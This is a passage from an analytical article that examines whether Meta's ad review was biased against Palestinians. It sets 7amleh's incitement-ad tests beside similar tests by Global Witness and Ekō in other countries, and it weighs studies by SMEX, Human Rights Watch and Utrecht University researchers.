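Meta's latest changes in response to the audit would do little to stop ads like these. In November 2024 it launched a system that sends Arabic content to moderators who are likely to understand the dialect, and it improved the channel through which groups such as 7amleh report problems. Both changes help human reviewers, who may never see an ad the software has approved.

Meta has since changed the software as well. In August 2026 it told Wired, an American technology magazine, that it had recently launched "new AI technology" to "better detect and block violating ads at upload", the stage at which 7amleh's ads got through. Meta was responding to 53 ads containing child sexual abuse imagery that the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, had found on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said many of those ads predated the new technology.

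Tech Transparency Project kept looking, and in *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, published in September 2026, it put the total at 332 ads that had passed Meta's review, most of them promoting AI image and video apps. The group says hundreds ran after Meta's statement. The number that ran after it may be lower, because several of the ads the group gives dates for ran between February and April. But the group reported one ad on 14 August, the day it started running, and found dozens more in the days after it sent Meta its full findings on 2 September. The new technology was therefore still missing indefensible ads.

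Meta's checks after approval did not make up for the failures of its automated review. The group reported 129 of the ads to Meta while they were running. In 73 cases Meta replied that the ad did not break its advertising standards, and in the other 56 that the ad was already gone. The replies took at least a week. Meta removed one ad but judged an identical copy acceptable, though it has had software for matching identical images since 2019.

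Some of these ads may have run even though Meta's software flagged them. A few came from Chinese agencies that resell Meta's advertising space. According to the Tech Transparency Project, Reuters has reported that Meta does not act immediately when its software flags these agencies' ads. Nothing suggests that Meta treated 7amleh's ads this way, but Meta does decide what happens after a classifier scores an ad.

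Like the pornographic ads, these mostly tested image and video detection, so they are only indirect evidence about Hebrew and Arabic text. The new technology could even work better on text. If Meta built it on a large language model, which learns languages from huge amounts of general writing, it would depend much less on labelled examples of Hebrew incitement. Meta did not address that in its statement to Wired, and 7amleh's May 2025 test came too early to measure how well the technology works on text.

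## Whether the failure was particular to Hebrew and to Palestinians

7amleh saw the approvals as bias against Palestinians and, according to The Intercept, also believed that Meta neglects languages other than English. Both could be true, but the 2023 test can't show either, because every test ad attacked Palestinians and none was in English. Meta might have approved the same ads if they had targeted Israelis or been written in English. The test does rule out a failure confined to Hebrew, since Meta also approved the Arabic ads.

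### The missing comparison

To test for bias against Palestinians, 7amleh would have needed a second set of ads that differed from the first only in their target, with each call to burn Gaza matched by a call to burn an Israeli city. To test whether Meta reviews other languages less carefully than English, it would have needed an English version of every ad. Ads about a group with no part in the war would also have helped, because Meta might be unusually strict about both sides of a conflict in the news.

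The sets of ads would have to match in format, audience and timing, and each set would need its own account. Meta may restrict an advertiser after rejecting an ad, so if the sets shared an account, one early rejection could change how Meta treated the remaining ads.

Such a test would not have to be large to reveal a strong bias. Suppose Meta approved all 19 ads about Palestinians but rejected r of 19 matching ads about Israelis. If the target made no difference, the chance of all the rejections falling on the ads about Israelis would be:

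C(19, r) / C(38, r)

C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r ads from n. The chance is about 5.3% for four rejections and 2.3% for five. Five rejections would therefore be fairly good evidence that Meta protected Israelis better, while one or two would show very little. If Meta approved all 38, its ad review would protect neither group.

7amleh doesn't explain why it wrote no ads about Israelis, but writing them would have been dangerous for a Palestinian group in November 2023. Human Rights Watch cites a report that by 17 October Israeli police had arrested or questioned at least 170 Palestinians over what they had said online. English versions of the existing ads would have been less risky and would have tested the claim that the failure was particular to Hebrew.

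### The same test in other countries

Global Witness and its partners ran similar tests in 2022, and Ekō ran one in Germany in February 2025, shortly before the federal election. They too withdrew their ads before anyone could see them.

| Test | Date | Language | Submitted | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar: incitement against the Rohingya | March 2022 | Burmese | 8 | 8 |
| Ethiopia: incitement against three ethnic groups | 2022 | Amharic | 12, then 2 | 12, then 2 |
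| Kenya: ethnic hate speech and calls to violence | 2022 | Swahili | 10, then 1 | 10, then 1 |
| Kenya: ethnic hate speech and calls to violence | 2022 | English | 10, then 1 | 10 after edits, then 1 |
| Norway: hate speech and disinformation | 2022 | Norwegian | 9 | 9 |
| Norway: hate speech and disinformation | 2022 | English | 3 | 3 |
| United States: election disinformation | 2022 | English | 10, then the same 10 | 3, then 2 |
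| United States: election disinformation | 2022 | Spanish | 10, then the same 10 | 2, then 5 |
| United States: death threats to election workers | November 2022 | English | 10 | 9 |
| United States: death threats to election workers | November 2022 | Spanish | 10 | 6 |
| 7amleh's first test | November 2023 | Hebrew and Arabic | 19, probably in each language | All |
| Germany: anti-Muslim and antisemitic ads | February 2025 | German | 10 | 5 |
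| 7amleh's repeat | May 2025 | Hebrew | 40 | 40 |

7amleh's result is typical of such tests. Meta approved every ad in the tests in Myanmar, Ethiopia, Kenya and Norway, none of which was about Palestinians. Meta could therefore have approved 7amleh's ads without any particular bias against Palestinians, although the other tests don't prove there was none.

The Ethiopian test comes closest to the missing comparison because Global Witness used equal numbers of texts attacking the Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayans, the country's three main ethnic groups. Meta approved all 12. The texts came from real Facebook posts that monitoring groups had already reported. Seven were no longer on Facebook when Global Witness published its results, so Meta's ad review had apparently approved wording that the company had taken down before. Global Witness also used known material in its Myanmar ads, copying it from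 a United Nations report, according to The Diplomat.

Language alone does not explain these results well. In Norway, a rich country, Meta approved English ads as readily as Norwegian ones. Some of the Norwegian test's material came from the manifesto of Anders Behring Breivik, the far-right terrorist who murdered 77 people there in 2011. In Kenya, Meta first rejected the English ads under its Grammar and Profanity policy, then approved them after Global Witness corrected the grammar and removed the swear words. Meta approved the Swahili ads without any edits. It seems to have checked the English ads more closely, but it objected to the swearing and not to the calls for violence.

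In the United States, Meta approved three more death threats in English than in Spanish, the opposite of what one would expect if it neglected other languages. The difference could easily be chance, because if language made no difference, 15 approvals among 20 ads would still split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time. Meta's software may well be worse in Hebrew than in English, but leaving aside the election disinformation, Meta approved 23 of the 24 English ads in these tests.

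Global Witness concluded that the country matters more than the language, and that Meta puts more effort into moderation in the United States. Meta rejected some ads in every American test, in both languages. However, Global Witness used election disinformation and threats to election workers in its American tests, and mostly ethnic hate speech elsewhere, so the topic might explain the difference. Some of the rejections may not have been about the content, because the first batch of disinformation ads came from an account outside the United States that had not completed Meta's authorization process. Meta could reject an accurate election ad for the same reason.

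Brazil is a better comparison because Global Witness tested election disinformation there too. Meta approved every ad in the first round in Brazil, compared with 12 of 40 submissions in the United States. This supports the idea that Meta reviews American ads more carefully, though not carefully enough to stop most of the death threats. Global Witness reported that YouTube and TikTok detected those threats.

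Germany is the other place where Meta rejected a substantial share of the test ads. According to Ynetnews' *X and Meta approved antisemitic and anti-Muslim content in Germany*, Meta approved five of Ekō's ten ads and X approved all ten. Among other things, the ads compared Muslim refugees to "vermin" and called for people to set fire to synagogues. Ynetnews doesn't break down Meta's five approvals by target. A breakdown might have shown whether Meta protected Jews better than Muslims.

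Chance is unlikely to explain why Meta rejected five of the ten German ads but approved all 40 of 7amleh's three months later. If all 50 ads had been equally likely to pass, the chance of all five rejections falling on the German ones would be about 1 in 8,400. But the ads were not alike. heise online's *Before the election* describes AI-generated pictures in the German ads, including burning synagogues and the inside of a gas chamber. Meta's image software may have caught some of these even if its text classifiers missed the wording. The Ethiopian ads were text on a plain background.

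Meta also had a stronger legal reason to be careful in Germany, because the European Commission was already examining whether the company complied with the European Union's rules for very large platforms. 7amleh aimed its repeat test at Israel and the West Bank, where those rules don't apply.

The tests also span three years, during which Meta changed its software and its rules. They support the view that Meta's ad review was failing widely, though it rejected more ads in the United States and Germany. But they can't separate the effects of country, topic and format.

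### Evidence of unequal treatment

An ad review that fails in many countries could still treat Palestinians worse than others. In a July 2025 study, SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights organisation, looked for such a difference in more than 4,500 ads about the war from the Ad Library, Meta's public archive of ads. It selected English-language ads in the United States with an estimated audience of over one million, from periods in October 2023, May 2024 and August 2024, and classified them as pro-Palestinian or pro-Israeli.

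SMEX found that among the ads Meta removed, the pro-Palestinian ones came down sooner, often on the day they appeared, and the pro-Israeli ones collected more views. Since all the ads were in English, a shortage of Hebrew or Arabic training data can't explain the difference. SMEX also gives examples of anti-Palestinian ads that Meta left up, including a video in which the American broadcaster Mark Levin says Palestinians "don't exist".

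Unlike 7amleh's test, SMEX's study has a comparison group, but it does not adjust for differences in who placed the ads. International aid organisations placed many of the pro-Palestinian ads, while media companies and advocacy groups placed most of the pro-Israeli ones. The study found that Meta had repeatedly removed ads from both Democracy Now, which SMEX classes as pro-Palestinian, and the pro-Israeli Jewish News Syndicate. In some cases Meta removed an ad from one page and left an identical ad running on another. Removal may therefore depend on the advertiser as well as the ad's content.

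Most of the removals were for missing disclaimers, so they provide little evidence of how Meta handles incitement. Meta also made them after approving the ads, whereas 7amleh tested the approval itself. SMEX complains that the files it downloaded do not record whether Meta removed an ad or how long it had been up, and it doesn't explain how it worked out the removal times. The study includes no reply from Meta.

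Human Rights Watch and Cristiano studied the opposite mistake, in which Meta restricts posts and accounts that broke no rule. In October 2023 Human Rights Watch asked the public, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, for examples of censorship of any viewpoint on Israel and Palestine. It received 1,285 reports by 28 November and kept 1,050 after checking the screenshots and other evidence. Of these, 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine and one involved support for Israel. Human Rights Watch called the censorship "systemic and global".

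The ratio of 1,049 to one is a poor measure of how Meta treats the two sides. Supporters of Palestine may have been more likely to see the appeal for cases or answer it. Human Rights Watch also says it dropped cases it couldn't confirm as "peaceful support for Palestine or Palestinians", a rule that, taken literally, would exclude every pro-Israeli post. It warns that its cases don't necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship. The cases are much better evidence that Meta wrongly restricted a lot of peaceful speech, because researchers checked each one.

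Most of that speech was in English, so weak Arabic software can't be the main cause. Meta most often cited its rule against spam. Software might mistake hundreds of people posting the same slogan for spam, whatever the slogan was, so some of these removals may have had no political cause. That doesn't explain why Instagram warned one user that a comment containing only Palestinian flags "may be hurtful to others". Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said that the company hid the flag in certain "offensive" contexts that broke its rules, and that it had no separate standard for the Palestinian flag. Meta blamed a bug for the reduced reach of some Instagram stories in the same month.

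A June 2026 study by Cristiano, a researcher at Utrecht University, analyses 3,520 cases that users submitted to 7amleh's reporting site between January 2021 and December 2025. It finds that Meta relied heavily on its policy against dangerous organisations and individuals. The researchers could identify a rule in only about a third of all cases, and this policy accounted for 57% of those. Among journalists' cases with an identifiable rule, the share was 71%.

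The submissions came from people who believed that Meta had treated them wrongly. Only 620 included a screenshot of the content, so for most cases the researchers had no image that might have shown whether Meta was right. The firmest evidence of error is that Meta reversed 926 decisions after 7amleh took them up, though a breakdown by date in the same study adds up to only 347. Meta also admitted to 248 wrongful removals after 7 October 2023, compared with 14 before. Cristiano takes this to mean that moderation got worse, but it may also mean that Meta looked at appeals more carefully or became more willing to admit mistakes.

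Cristiano calls the overall pattern "structural and intentional" erasure. In 7amleh's *New Research Reveals Systematic Suppression of Palestinian Digital Content Across Meta Platforms* (2026), Nashif attributes it to "deeper structural bias and racism". But Cristiano acknowledges that the data can't show whether Meta is more likely to wrongly moderate Palestinian content than other content. Without that comparison, the data can't establish discrimination, let alone intent. Kishtwari (2026), in *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds*, reports that the British outlet Novara Media asked Meta for comment, but the article contains no reply.

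Cristiano considers the comparison impossible because Meta does not share the necessary data. Meta gave outsiders more access for the 2022 audit, which found a gap between Arabic and Hebrew. That gap is stronger evidence of unequal treatment than a collection of complaints, although the auditors did not test ad review.
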